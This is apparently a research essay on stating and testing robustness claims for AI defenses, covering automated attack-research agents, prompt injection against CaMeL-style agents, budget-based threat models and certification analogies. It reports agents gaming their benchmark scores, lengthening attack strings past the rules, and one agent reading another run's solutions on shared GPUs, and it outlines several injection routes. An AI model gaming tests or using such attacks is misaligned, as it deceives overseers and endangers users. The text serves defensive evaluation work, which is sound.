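Tuning alone closed about half of the gap between the best old method and the agent's, and closing the rest required changes to the algorithm. The tuner had 2,500 trials across the 25 methods and the agent had about 100, although nobody limited how much the agent could think between trials. On the two new models, the agent's method did much better than anything tuning produced, so its advantage extended beyond the models used to develop it. But on Llama-2-7B it did worse than the best untuned method. An attacker with a few good algorithms would therefore be better off trying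 several than relying on the one with the best average.

The comparison is a little unfair to some of the old methods. Nine of the 33 have parts designed for jailbreaking, such as rewards from a model that judges harmfulness, and the researchers removed or changed most of these to make every method a plain optimizer. *Claudini* acknowledges that a method that ranks poorly on random tokens may still be a good jailbreak.

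According to *Claudini*, the agents mostly recombined existing ideas, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. The agent's best method against Meta-SecAlign, for example, takes its framework from one published algorithm and a way of rescaling gradients from another. It sums the loss over several parallel searches, where the original averaged it, and uses quite different settings. One of the leading methods against the safeguard model merges two published algorithms and makes larger changes to the string early in the search than later on. A human specialist would recognize nearly all of these changes.

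The agent's methods still improved substantially over a run. The third version averaged a loss of 3.55, worse than the best method already in the library, and the fifty-third averaged 1.85.

If agents mainly recombine existing methods, they should do worse with fewer methods to draw on. The researchers tested this by removing the library and leaving the agents only GCG, the 2023 algorithm from which many of the other methods descend. The best loss that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved worsened from 0.12 to 2.12, which corresponds to a fall in probability per token from about 89% to about 12%. Opus 4.6's training data presumably covered many of the missing methods, so recalling a paper seems to be a poor substitute for having working code and results to study. The early 2025 agents in *AutoAdvExBench* gained little from an earlier attack paper, but newer agents can use prior work, at least when it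 comes as code.

Because an agent of this kind depends on earlier work, a defense might survive it without being robust. A defense that resembles earlier ones will face many relevant published attacks, but an unusual new design may survive only because nobody has yet published the technique the agent would need. A human expert may come up with that technique.

The results do not depend on a single company's model. *Claudini* ran the loop with four different agents, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6. The developer of a closed model can refuse to help with attack research or close the accounts of people who ask for it, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A budget claim should therefore assume that outside attackers have agents too.

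### When the agent games its score

During the run against the safeguard model, the agent began to improve its score without improving its algorithm. Some versions searched for a lucky random starting point, and others started from the best string found in an earlier run. The benchmark counted only the computation each version used, so it left out the earlier run's work. The researchers discovered this by tracing how each version had developed from previous ones, and they excluded these versions when choosing the best method.

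A real attacker would not regard the second trick as cheating, since someone who already has a good string will naturally start from it. The problem was that the benchmark did not count the computation the agent used during research as part of the finished attack. A tester who missed this would report that the method breaks the defense with little computation, when it only works with the results of an earlier search that used a lot.

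Gaming can also make a defense look better than it is. An agent that uses fifty of its hundred trials to search for lucky starting points has only half its research budget left for finding a better attack. Its score keeps falling, so the log looks like steady research. Testing finished methods on new queries, as *Claudini* does, catches much of this, since a string saved from old queries may be of little use on new ones. But this test happens only after the agent has used up its budget.

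### A lower bound on what?

*Claudini* calls its results a "lower bound" on what research agents can do, arguing that the loop held the agents back. They had to run a complete attack to learn anything, whereas a human researcher tries half-formed ideas, looks at why an attack failed and develops a feel for how the model responds. The paper suggests that a set-up with smaller experiments could produce new ideas as well as new combinations.

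This is hard to dispute as a claim about what agents can do. The agents found these algorithms, and later agents with better tools should do at least as well on the same problem. But it shouldn't be read as a lower bound on how well agents would do against defenses in general, because this problem suited them in several ways.

The agents had white-box access. This is realistic for the two targets, whose weights anyone can download, but an outsider attacking a company's hosted model has no gradients. The researchers also obtained the reported 100% success rate on Meta-SecAlign by feeding the optimizer's chosen token numbers directly to the model. If someone writes those tokens out as text, the model may split the text into different tokens, and the attack may then fail. An attacker who can only send an email would have to solve this problem first.

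The loss is also an unusually informative score. If a new optimizer lowers the loss from 2.5 to 2.3, the agent knows that the change helped, even though the attack still fails. If a filter only blocks or allows each attempt, the agent cannot tell which of a hundred blocked attempts came closest to succeeding. Some of the gradual improvement in a research loop comes from the detailed feedback that the loss provides, so success at lowering a loss is weak evidence that an agent would succeed against a target that gives no feedback until an attack works.

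The trials needed little compute because the models were small. *Claudini* approximates the compute for a loss and its gradient as six operations per parameter and token. With 25 tokens and 7 billion parameters, that is about 10^12 operations, so a trial of 10^15 operations allows roughly a thousand gradient steps. With a trillion parameters, it would allow about seven. But this objection is weaker than the other two, because the Meta-SecAlign result shows that an agent can develop an attack on small models and run only the finished version on a large one.

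### Attackers that see only responses

Most commercial systems show an attacker only their responses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested what a language model can do as an attacker under this limit, using a benchmark of 21 scenarios. The attacker sees each response and can change its approach over 15 rounds, while the defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time with their first message, depending on the defender, and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

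The attackers had 15 tries instead of one, so adaptation may not explain all of this rise. If each independent try had a 1% chance of success, 15 tries would succeed at least once 14% of the time. A comparison with 15 unrelated first messages would separate the effect of adaptation from that of extra tries. Without that comparison, the figures show that one-message tests are far too short, but not how much the attackers learned.

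Jain and colleagues used three attacking models, which together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. The maximum possible ratio was three, so there was little overlap. A defense that one agent has failed to break may therefore have plenty of weaknesses that a different agent would find. The weaknesses were also concentrated in particular scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar totals as defenders, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The intervals around these figures are wide but do not overlap.

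An attacker of this kind works on one scenario at a time, which is closer to running an attack than to inventing a method. *SIR* (August 2026) describes an attacker that learns from its own failures. The researchers tested it on three frontier computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer on a user's behalf, and compared it with a hand-written fixed injection and two other automated attackers, MUZZLE and StepJack. SIR had the highest success rate on all three agents. The agents looked robust against the fixed injection, and nearly so against attackers that optimized each injection separately. Under attack, the agents still finished 94–98% of the users' tasks, so a user would often have had no sign that anything was wrong.

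The comparison suggests that attackers do better when they remember what they learned on earlier tasks. An attacker that starts from nothing each time can spend its whole budget rediscovering the same obstacles, while one with memory uses its early failures to build a method, so later attempts use less of the budget. Two testers who report the same number of queries may therefore have run attacks of very different strength.

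Other researchers have run a similar research loop against a target that gives the attacker no gradients. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) concerns "skills", packages of instructions that a coding agent loads when needed and that an attacker can tamper with. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap open-weight model, writes each new attack strategy as a program. The program disguises a fixed injection, the closed-weight target runs in an isolated environment, and fixed rules determine whether the attack worked. Strategies that succeed often enough go into a library, and the attacker model reads them and their success rates before writing the next one. It also gets a list of known techniques and an instruction not to reinvent them, which is meant to push it beyond recombination. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies automated research to attacking agents already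 in production.

Another approach is to train the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes RL-HAMMER, in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model from scratch. The research budget goes mainly into training, and the trained model can then write new attacks using little more of the budget.

Automated attackers do not always improve on existing attacks. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, tried the automated attack from *AutoDojo* on agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found little improvement over the benchmark's original attacks. The researchers attribute the weak result to this pairing of attack and model, and they left the test out of their adaptive results because it put so little extra pressure on the defense. They were right to do so. If they had reported the low success rate as evidence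 that the defense survived an automated attacker, readers could not have told whether the defense was strong or the attack was weak. The researchers could see the problem only because they had the original attacks for comparison.

The attackers that are easiest for outsiders to get may be weak ones. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, almost none of the adaptive attackers in the literature can be rerun when a new frontier model comes out, because their developers withhold the code or the trained attacker for fear of misuse. The only reproducible open-source attacker the paper found, Meta's Siren, had a very low success rate even against the previous generation of models. *Claudini* was released with code, but its attacks need the target's weights. An outside laboratory that wants to test a closed model with a strong automated attacker may therefore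 have to build one, and its result will depend on how well it builds the attacker.

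## Choosing what kind of claim to make

A developer who has tested a defense can make four kinds of claim about it. For the email filter, they would be:

- A fixed score: the filter let through 2% of a published set of 500 injections.
- An unlimited claim: no attacker can get past the filter, and testers who put no artificial limit on computation tried and failed.
- A budget claim: attackers with stated access and starting knowledge who spend 200 expert hours have at most a 5% chance of finding a method that beats the filter on more than 10% of the goals.
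- A guarantee: the design of the assistant rules out a certain kind of harm whatever the email contains, and a proof of this does not depend on anyone searching for attacks.

A fixed score is cheap to produce, and anyone can repeat the test on next month's version or on a competitor's product. A bad score is also enough to show that a defense is weak. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI describes such a test on four commercial models. FAR.AI combined mostly public jailbreaks into about 1,500 attacks and looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain (here, at least 75% of the questions). It found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at under $300 in usage fees each, and none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show that the first two models were poorly protected, and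 no test with a stronger attacker is needed to establish that. They show much less about the other two. Gleave calls the test a minimum standard because FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that change in response to refusals.

### Any attacker, or an attacker who counts the cost

Nasr and colleagues argue for the unlimited claim, because they ask whether a defense works rather than how hard it is to break. They accept that many real mechanisms are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. A day on a GPU cluster is far less computation than that, and many attackers can rent one.

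Claiming that a defense is robust against an attacker with an unlimited research budget prevents the developer from choosing a conveniently low budget. But testers have to stop at some point, so if all their attacks fail, they have only shown that the defense is robust up to the budget they spent, which the unlimited claim leaves out.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should make attacks expensive rather than impossible. They imagine asking two models to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first try, and the other only on the tenth. A test that allows ten tries reports a 100% attack success rate for both, although the second model takes ten times as much effort to break, which may be enough to deter an attacker.

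An attacker can choose the cheapest method, so a defense that makes another method more expensive may not raise the minimum cost of an attack. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, moving from a 0.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one made a gradient attack 20 times as expensive but a simple template attack only 2.8 times as expensive. They did not test attacks adapted to a particular defense, so the true minimum may be lower than any cost they measured.

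### When a higher price protects

A rough calculation shows where each side is right. Suppose an attacker spends F to obtain a method, by research or by buying it. Each use costs c and succeeds with probability q, and a success is worth v. If the method can be used N times before the developer closes the hole, the attack pays when

N(qv − c) > F

An attacker who wants to steal ordinary emails worth $5 each might spend $20,000 developing a method that gets past a company's filter 10% of the time and costs one cent per attempt. The attacker gains 49 cents per attempt on average and needs about 41,000 attempts to break even. If the company notices and repairs the filter after 10,000 attempts, the attacker has lost about $15,000, and a sensible one would not have started, even though the filter could be broken.

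A high research cost gives little protection once a break can be reused widely. Suppose ten companies use the same filter, and each takes 10,000 emails to notice the attack. N is then 100,000, and the attack makes a profit. The attack also becomes profitable if the attacker sells the method or someone posts it online, since F is then close to zero for everybody else.

It also gives little protection when one success is worth a lot. If a single forwarded email would let the attacker steal $1 million, the $20,000 is a good investment even for one attempt. People who want help with a weapon may not be seeking money. According to Gleave, the best-protected models now take a determined expert weeks to break, and jailbreaks are starting to resemble "zero-days", the unpublished software flaws that attackers buy and hoard. Weeks of work will deter a casual attacker, but probably not a well-funded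 group with a specific plan.

Ehghaghi and colleagues are right when an attack's reward is modest and the developer can detect and fix the break quickly. When one success is very valuable or a break spreads faster than the fix, any break within the attacker's budget is a serious failure, so Nasr and colleagues are right. Even then, it helps the developer to know whether a break takes a week or a year, since that is how long it has to find the vulnerability first.

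The same calculation partly answers the objection that developers will choose whatever budget their defense survives. The attack becomes unprofitable when F exceeds N(qv − c), which is $49,000 for the ten companies. Both the developer and a critic can work this out before testing. A claim to have withstood $5,000 of research would be true but clearly too weak for this use. *Schneider on Security* likewise advises designers to decide on the threats first, because otherwise they may defend against the wrong adversary. It adds that motivation can substitute for funding, so the dollar figure should be treated as a minimum. A developer could still spend an adequate budget badly.

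### SIKE and the best known attack

Both sides appeal to cryptography. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow its idea of a work factor, and Nasr and colleagues treat cryptographic hardness as real hardness, which AI defenses lack.

For a password, the work factor is simple to compute. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters, so a computer that tries a million per second needs at most 58 hours to find the right one. That figure doesn't apply to an attacker who finds a mistake in the login program. For a whole cipher or key exchange, cryptographers calculate how much computation the best attack they know would take and choose parameters large enough to make it impractical, so the result depends on nobody finding a better attack.

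SIKE was a method for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public channel, designed to stay secure against quantum computers. It was built on a 2011 scheme and was a candidate in the competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. *The Case for SIKE* (Costello, 2021) defended it under the heading "A decade unscathed". Costello, a member of the SIKE team, admitted to a strong bias. Experts agreed on the best known attack, and a short formula gave the number of steps it needed. For SIKEp434, the smallest version, this was at least 2^117 steps on an ordinary computer, even for an attacker with more memory than exists in the world. A separate analysis based on attackers' budgets suggested that SIKE could safely use smaller parameters. The paper also announced $55,000 in prizes for breaking two miniature versions.

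In July 2022, Castryck and Decru released *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, with a program that broke SIKEp434, the smallest version, in about an hour on one processor core. An hour is roughly 2^43 clock cycles, so the estimate was too high by a factor of at least 2^74. The largest version, SIKEp751, took about 20 hours, according to Sutherland (2022), *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*. By the old formula, it should have been 2^118 times as hard to break as SIKEp434, but it was only about 20 times as hard.

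The secret in SIKE is a path from a public starting curve to another curve, and earlier attacks searched for the whole path. Each party also had to publish where its path sends certain agreed points, because the other party needs this information to complete the exchange. Castryck and Decru combined these points with a theorem from 1997 to test a guess about the first part of the path. The test almost never produces a certain rare kind of mathematical object unless the guess is correct. An attacker can therefore recover the path piece by piece, which takes a few hundred tests for SIKEp434. Sutherland notes that the published points had always been a concern, but nobody had used them successfully against the standard version.

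The 2^117 figure could not have covered this discovery, because it measured the computation needed to run a known attack, not the research needed to find a new one. Costello's other argument was closer to a claim about research budget. He held that a problem's age matters less than how long the best attack on it has gone without improvement, which for SIKE was ten years. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate, a decade without one is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of about one in four that one arrives in the next year. Costello also listed five older problems in public-key cryptography, all of which had suffered better attacks within about ten years of their introduction. He meant this to show how unusual SIKE was, but it is at least as good a reason to expect that someone would find a better attack on SIKE too.

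A budget claim covers only the discoveries that attackers like those in the test would probably make. The theorem behind the SIKE attack had been in print for 25 years, so in principle it was part of any attacker's starting knowledge K, but nobody had seen the connection. Testers can't find someone who would see it by hiring more people who think like the previous ones. An unlimited test has the same limitation, because running the old attack with more computation would never have produced the new one. Cryptographic hardness, the standard to which Nasr and colleagues compare AI defenses, also depends on what capable people have so far failed to find.

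This limitation matters less for AI defenses than it might seem, at least for now, because most of the published breaks needed no brilliant idea. Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen defenses with well-known techniques, and a reasonable research budget should be enough to find such failures. A new idea could still break a defense that has survived such a budget, as happened when Castryck and Decru broke SIDH.

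SIKE is also relevant to the objection that budget claims are falsely precise. A figure such as "at most 5%" may suggest knowledge that nobody has, and the SIKE estimates, stated to the nearest power of two, show how misleading such precision can be. Separating the measurement from the inference addresses this. "Six attempts with this budget, from this starting knowledge, all failed" describes what happened, and it stays true after somebody breaks the defense. The 5% is an inference about further attempts of the same kind, and six attempts are far too few to support it. A fixed score of 2% has the same problem and gives the reader less warning of it.

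### Guarantees against small changes

With a guarantee, the defender doesn't have to predict what attackers might discover, as long as the guarantee's assumptions hold. Randomized smoothing provides one for image classifiers. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the classifier labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "truck". An attacker who changes the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Some copies may now land where the classifier gives a different label, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is small compared with σ. In the worst case for the defender, the share labeled "truck" falls to

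Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the total size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value in the picture. "Truck" remains the majority label as long as this share is above one half, which is true whenever

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This argument holds regardless of how the attacker chose δ or how the classifier works internally, so it also applies to attacks that no one has invented yet.

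With σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p = 90%, the guarantee covers changes of total size up to 0.64. Attacks on small color pictures are usually allowed to change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8/255, for a total of up to 1.74. To cover that with the same noise, the classifier would have to give the same label to about 99.975% of the noisy copies. The defender can only estimate this share by sampling, and would need about 27,000 copies, all with the same label, to establish it with 99.9% confidence. The small remaining uncertainty comes from the defender's own random noise, which the defender can sample as often as needed, whereas the d in a budget claim concerns attackers, who are much harder to sample.

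Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but lowers accuracy, because it hides details that the classifier uses. Classifying each picture also takes thousands of runs instead of one. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the truck if the total change exceeds the limit.

Certified defenses do not carry over easily to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that these defenses relied on bounded changes to the input. An attacker who writes a jailbreak or an injection can usually write anything, so the defender cannot assume a small bound δ on the changes. They therefore see little hope of principled defenses for language models.

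### Guarantees for agents

For prompt injection, one way around this problem is to limit what the agent can do while leaving the attacker free to write anything. CaMeL, a 2025 design described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), does this with two language models. The planner sees the user's request but no outside text, and it writes a short program that sets out every step. The quarantined model reads the outside text and does jobs such as summarizing, but it cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

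If the user asks the email assistant to send Julie a summary of the meeting notes, the program will fetch the notes, have the quarantined model summarize them and send the summary to Julie. An injection in the notes can't add a step that forwards private documents to a stranger, because the planner finished the program before any model read the notes. This property is called control-flow integrity. The injection can still corrupt the summary that Julie receives. CaMeL can also enforce policies on data, such as allowing private files to go only to people with permission to read them, but someone has to write those policies.

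The guarantee assumes that the planner sees only trusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this assumption can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. A second agent fetched the applications from a database that contained an injection, and the coordinator pasted the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, which handles messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, and the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that every system of this kind with more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted data has this flaw.

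The fixed attacks in the researchers' benchmark succeeded only 0.2% of the time on the flawed arrangement, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. A developer who relied on that score would have missed a vulnerability that the researchers could prove existed. After they fixed it by making agents pass instructions and untrusted data to each other separately, no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

A further assumption is that the interpreter works correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, whose flexible features make programs hard to analyze in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

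Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces usefulness vary with the task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes performance as comparable with and without CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of fairly simple office tasks. On a set of 112 industrial tasks that need several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Closing the security hole between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The planner must anticipate everything, including the format of data it will never see, and stronger models are better at this.

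Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with about 40 branches each to cover whatever might appear. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of unrestricted frontier models. The branches also created a new vulnerability. A typical program includes a step to close any cookie notice, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. The model that reads the screen identifies the advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity is still intact, because the agent has followed its program exactly.

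Policies on data help little here, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defense against such attacks on computer-use agents can only be probabilistic, and they test two defenses that cross-check what the screen-reading model reports. A developer who adopts this design can guarantee that no injected text adds a step to the program. But the developer can find out how hard it is to fool the screen-reading model only by having people or agents try, with a stated budget.

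## Specifying the attacker and the budget

A budget of "200 expert hours" is too vague for another laboratory to reproduce. One team might spend those hours with the filter's code, a capable AI agent and a library of published attacks, while another might write emails without knowing that a filter exists. A developer who doesn't specify these details can run the weaker test and still report 200 hours. Developers should therefore record about a dozen such details before the test begins.

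### What the attacker wants and starts with

The first entry is the attacker's goal, with a threshold for success. Getting the email assistant to print a particular word may be far easier than getting it to forward a private file, so a filter could fail the first test and pass the second. Without a threshold, the developer and a critic can disagree about whether a method that works on 8% of the goals counts as a break. The developer should also state how it will judge each attempt.

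An attacker's access can differ between developing an attack and using it. They may study a downloaded copy of the filter with full white-box access, but only be able to send an email when they carry out the attack. Smartcard evaluators have a similar problem with "open samples", special cards on which they can run their own test programs or bypass some protections. Under ENISA's rules, they score an attack developed on such a card twice. One score is for the attack as they carried it out, with extra points for obtaining the card, and the other is for the attack as an outsider would have to do it without the card. The lower score normally counts. AI testers could likewise use white-box access to find weaknesses quickly, then estimate the budget an attacker would need without it. If the developer doesn't state the attacker's access, readers may take a failed black-box attack as evidence that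 the defense also resists attackers who have the weights.

The attacker's knowledge of the defense needs its own entry, since attackers beat the MELON defense 76% of the time without knowing its design and 95% of the time once they knew it. ENISA gives up to nine points to an attack that requires secret information, so secrecy can raise a smart card's rating. Card makers earn those points by keeping the information in audited, tightly controlled facilities. Few AI developers could show that they protect a filter's design this well, so they should follow Kerckhoffs' principle and let the attackers read the design.

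The specification should date the attacker's starting library and state what it includes and excludes. In one *Claudini* experiment, the agents started with a single published method but had internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 found another published attack online and downloaded a small model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the method it had. A GPT-5.5 agent also noticed a second research run on the same GPUs, read its solutions and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. In both cases, the agents had a larger library than the one they were given. Professional testers have the same problem when they bring private attacks from earlier jobs. ENISA tells evaluators to rate an attack by how difficult it would be for people outside the laboratory, who don't have those private attacks.

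### Who does the research

"An AI agent attacked the filter" could describe very different tests. In *Claudini*, agents worked from the same library, but the best methods from Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.6 reached losses of 0.24 and 0.26 on new targets (lower is better), while those from GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 reached 2.10 and 3.64. Tuning the settings of an old method gave 2.45. A lab that used only GLM-5.1 would have concluded that agents are worse than routine tuning.

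The specification should name the attacking agent's version and its tools, such as internet access, code execution and GPUs. It should also record whether the agent refuses attack work. An agent that declines half of its tasks still uses tokens and days, so the logged budget will overstate how much attacking it did. Testers can count the refusals and include at least one agent that does not refuse.

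How much an attacker can do in an hour depends on their skill. ENISA defines an expert as someone who can devise new attack techniques or adapt complex ones to a new protection, while a "proficient" attacker follows existing procedures and adjusts settings as the manual describes. Two hundred hours of proficient work would therefore mostly repeat known attacks. The count should also include the time people spend guiding agents. In *Claudini*, the researchers moved their agent to a new target model whenever progress stalled and could step in if it got stuck or gamed its score, but the paper does not report how many hours this took.

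### What the research uses up

If the budget covers only experiments, an agent that thinks for a minute before each experiment has nominally the same budget as an agent that thinks for an hour. *Claudini* set no limit on tokens, and one of its GPT-5.5 runs used 260 million, or about 2.6 million per experiment.

Compute matters most for attacks that train a model or calculate gradients. If the stated budget omits compute, readers cannot tell whether such an attack failed or the testers stopped it early.

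Queries to the target are a separate entry in the budget because the defender can see them. Nasr and colleagues note that the standard version of GCG, a gradient attack, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, which makes 256,000 queries for one short string. Nobody will notice these queries if the attacker runs the model on their own GPU, but a hosted service might notice and block them. In that case, a test that allowed unlimited queries would describe an attacker who could not operate against the service.

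The specification also needs to state how many accounts the attacker can buy and how many flagged messages the attacker can send. Suppose the developer closes an account after 20 flagged messages, and a new account costs $5. An attacker who sends 50,000 flagged messages then needs 2,500 accounts, which cost $12,500. If the developer exempts its testers from account closures, the test leaves out this cost. If the developer instead counts a closed account as a failed attack, it assumes that a real attacker would not open another.

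Calendar time has to match how long a successful attack would stay useful. ENISA compares two smartcards. The first holds only its owner's keys, which the issuer cancels within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. The second holds keys for the whole system, so an attack that takes a year can still be worthwhile. Calendar time also limits how much sequential work people and agents can do, and a total of hours does not show that limit.

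### What one use of the method may cost

The run budget needs more than one number. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) separates an attack's computation into improving the prompt and sampling answers to it. Most gradient attacks use nearly all of it to improve the prompt. In GCG with its default settings, sampling the single answer at the end takes less than 0.01% of the operations.

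Beyer and colleagues sampled more answers and reached the same success rate with up to 100 times less computation, or raised success by up to 37 percentage points with the same computation. A run budget stated only in operations can therefore describe a weak or a strong attack, depending on how many answers the attacker samples. Attack length matters too. One *Claudini* agent made its attack string longer than the rules allowed when it ran out of real improvements.

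### Comparing operations, queries, hours and dollars

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to count floating-point operations (FLOPs) because the count does not depend on the GPU or software and puts very different attacks on one scale. They acknowledge that it ignores memory limits, delays and how well the work divides among machines. The count also leaves out human thought, and outsiders can only guess it for a closed model.

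A less obvious problem is which models' operations to count. Ehghaghi and colleagues include those of a judge with 8 billion parameters. The judge reads about 2,000 tokens to check each response, while the target writes about 250. By their formula, the judge accounts for roughly 90% of the operations in a template attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 99% on a half-billion-parameter one. This helps explain why attacking the larger model appeared to take only 2.8 times as many operations as attacking the smaller one. If a person had read the answers instead of a judge model, the increase would have been much larger.

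Queries are easy to count, but they miss everything the attacker does elsewhere. Hours say little when one person can supervise a hundred agents.

If every entry is in dollars, a developer can add them up and compare the total with what an attacker would gain. But attackers pay different prices. A student may have free university GPUs, and a criminal may use stolen accounts. Prices also change quickly. If the price of agent work halves every year, research that costs $20,000 today will cost $5,000 in two years, and a better agent may need less work to do the same research. ENISA has the same difficulty with equipment, which it classes as standard up to €10,000 and bespoke above €200,000. It expects to revise its lists as tools get cheaper, and a high-end GPU card is already in the standard class. The developer should record the quantities first, then the prices and their date, so that a later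 reader can recalculate the total.

### Research on a substitute target

Attackers can do much of their research without using the target. They develop the attack on a surrogate, a similar system that they control, and use the target only at the end. Ehghaghi and colleagues report optimizing attack prompts on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, and sending the finished prompts to Qwen3-8B, though their methods section names a different surrogate. The prompts succeeded on 15% of the harmful requests. More computation on the surrogate soon stopped helping, and the rate never reached 50%. This would count as a break if the defense's claimed limit were 10%, but not if it were 50%.

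A closer surrogate can take an attacker much further. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) attacked the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites, which has a security chip made by Infineon. Roche found an open, programmable card based on a similar Infineon chip and used it to learn how the company's signature code works. He discovered that the code leaks secret information through a physical signal, designed an attack on the card and then demonstrated it on a YubiKey. Two newer Infineon products have the same flaw, so research on one target gave attackers a start on several others.

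Under ENISA's rules, when evaluators use a feature of an open sample, the developer has to analyze whether a "sibling product" already on the market offers attackers the same feature. For an AI defense, sibling products could be open-weight models from the same family, older releases of the filter and other products that contain it. When evaluators invent a new type of attack, the rules let its development time count toward the score only until a date that the certification authorities set. After that, the product gets no credit for this work, because attackers no longer need to repeat it.

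### Attack potential in Common Criteria

These rules belong to Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. Its evaluators score the effort behind an attack in points, and this score is called the attack potential. The general version, in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), adds points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. A certificate covers attackers only up to a stated level. For example, FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from Sweden's certification body, describes an evaluation level that assures resistance to "Basic" attackers and does not consider attacks that need "Moderate" potential or more. This is close to a budget claim, but it does not state a probability.

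ENISA's smartcard version replaces the window of opportunity factor with access to samples, adds a factor for open samples, and scores identifying an attack separately from exploiting it. The table gives the range of points for each factor and the scores for one example.

| Factor | Points for identifying | Points for exploiting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (under an hour) to 6 (over four months) | 0 to 10 | 5 + 0 |
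| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 7 (experts in several fields) | 0 to 6 | 5 + 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 9 (held by a few individuals) | 0 to 5 | 0 + 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 (under 10) to 3 (over 100) | 0 to 6 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (none) to 7 (several bespoke kinds) | 0 to 8 | 1 + 2 |
| Open samples | 0 (not needed) to 9 (never leave the developer) | Not allowed | 0 |
| Total | | | 11 + 2 = 13 |

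The example comes from *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a presentation for an industry body that certifies secure devices. The attack takes over the protected area of a phone's processor by combining four software flaws. O'Donoghue gives each flaw 6 to 8 points for identification but does not score the whole attack. The example assumes that one expert needed one to four months to find all four flaws, using standard equipment and public information, and that a beginner can then run the finished program in under an hour.

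A total of 13 falls in the lowest band, 0 to 15, which earns no rating. "Basic" starts at 16 points, "Enhanced-Basic" at 21, "Moderate" at 25 and "High" at 31. If evaluators scored the four flaws separately and added the results, they would get 24 to 32 points, or Enhanced-Basic to High. ENISA's rules require one score for the whole attack, and O'Donoghue objects that the method does not really consider attacks with several parts.

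He has other objections that also apply to AI systems. The smartcard scale suits physical attacks, which need laboratory equipment and destroy samples. For connected devices, remote attacks matter far more, and an attack that scales to many devices is catastrophic even if breaking one is not. He also lists AI agents as a new topic for the time factor, but they could change the expertise factor too. If a layman with an agent found the four flaws within a week, the score would drop from 13 to 5, even though the phone was the same.

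AI developers should copy the list of factors and the separate scores, but not add the scores together. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether 20 points came from a rare expert or an expensive machine, and AI agents may make the expert unnecessary long before the machine becomes cheap. The weights are also a matter of judgment. More than six months of work scores 19 points on the general scale, more than any other factor can, but only 6 for identification on the smartcard scale.

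A high rating is no guarantee either. According to NinjaLab, the laboratory where Roche works, the Infineon flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. ENISA's guidance suggests one to three person-months of testing for a product built on a certified chip. Even at one person-month each, 80 evaluations come to more than six person-years of work. That total is not equivalent to one large budget, because the evaluators had to divide their time among many kinds of attack, and probably none of them spent as long on this piece of code as Roche did.

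### What a *Claudini* run costs

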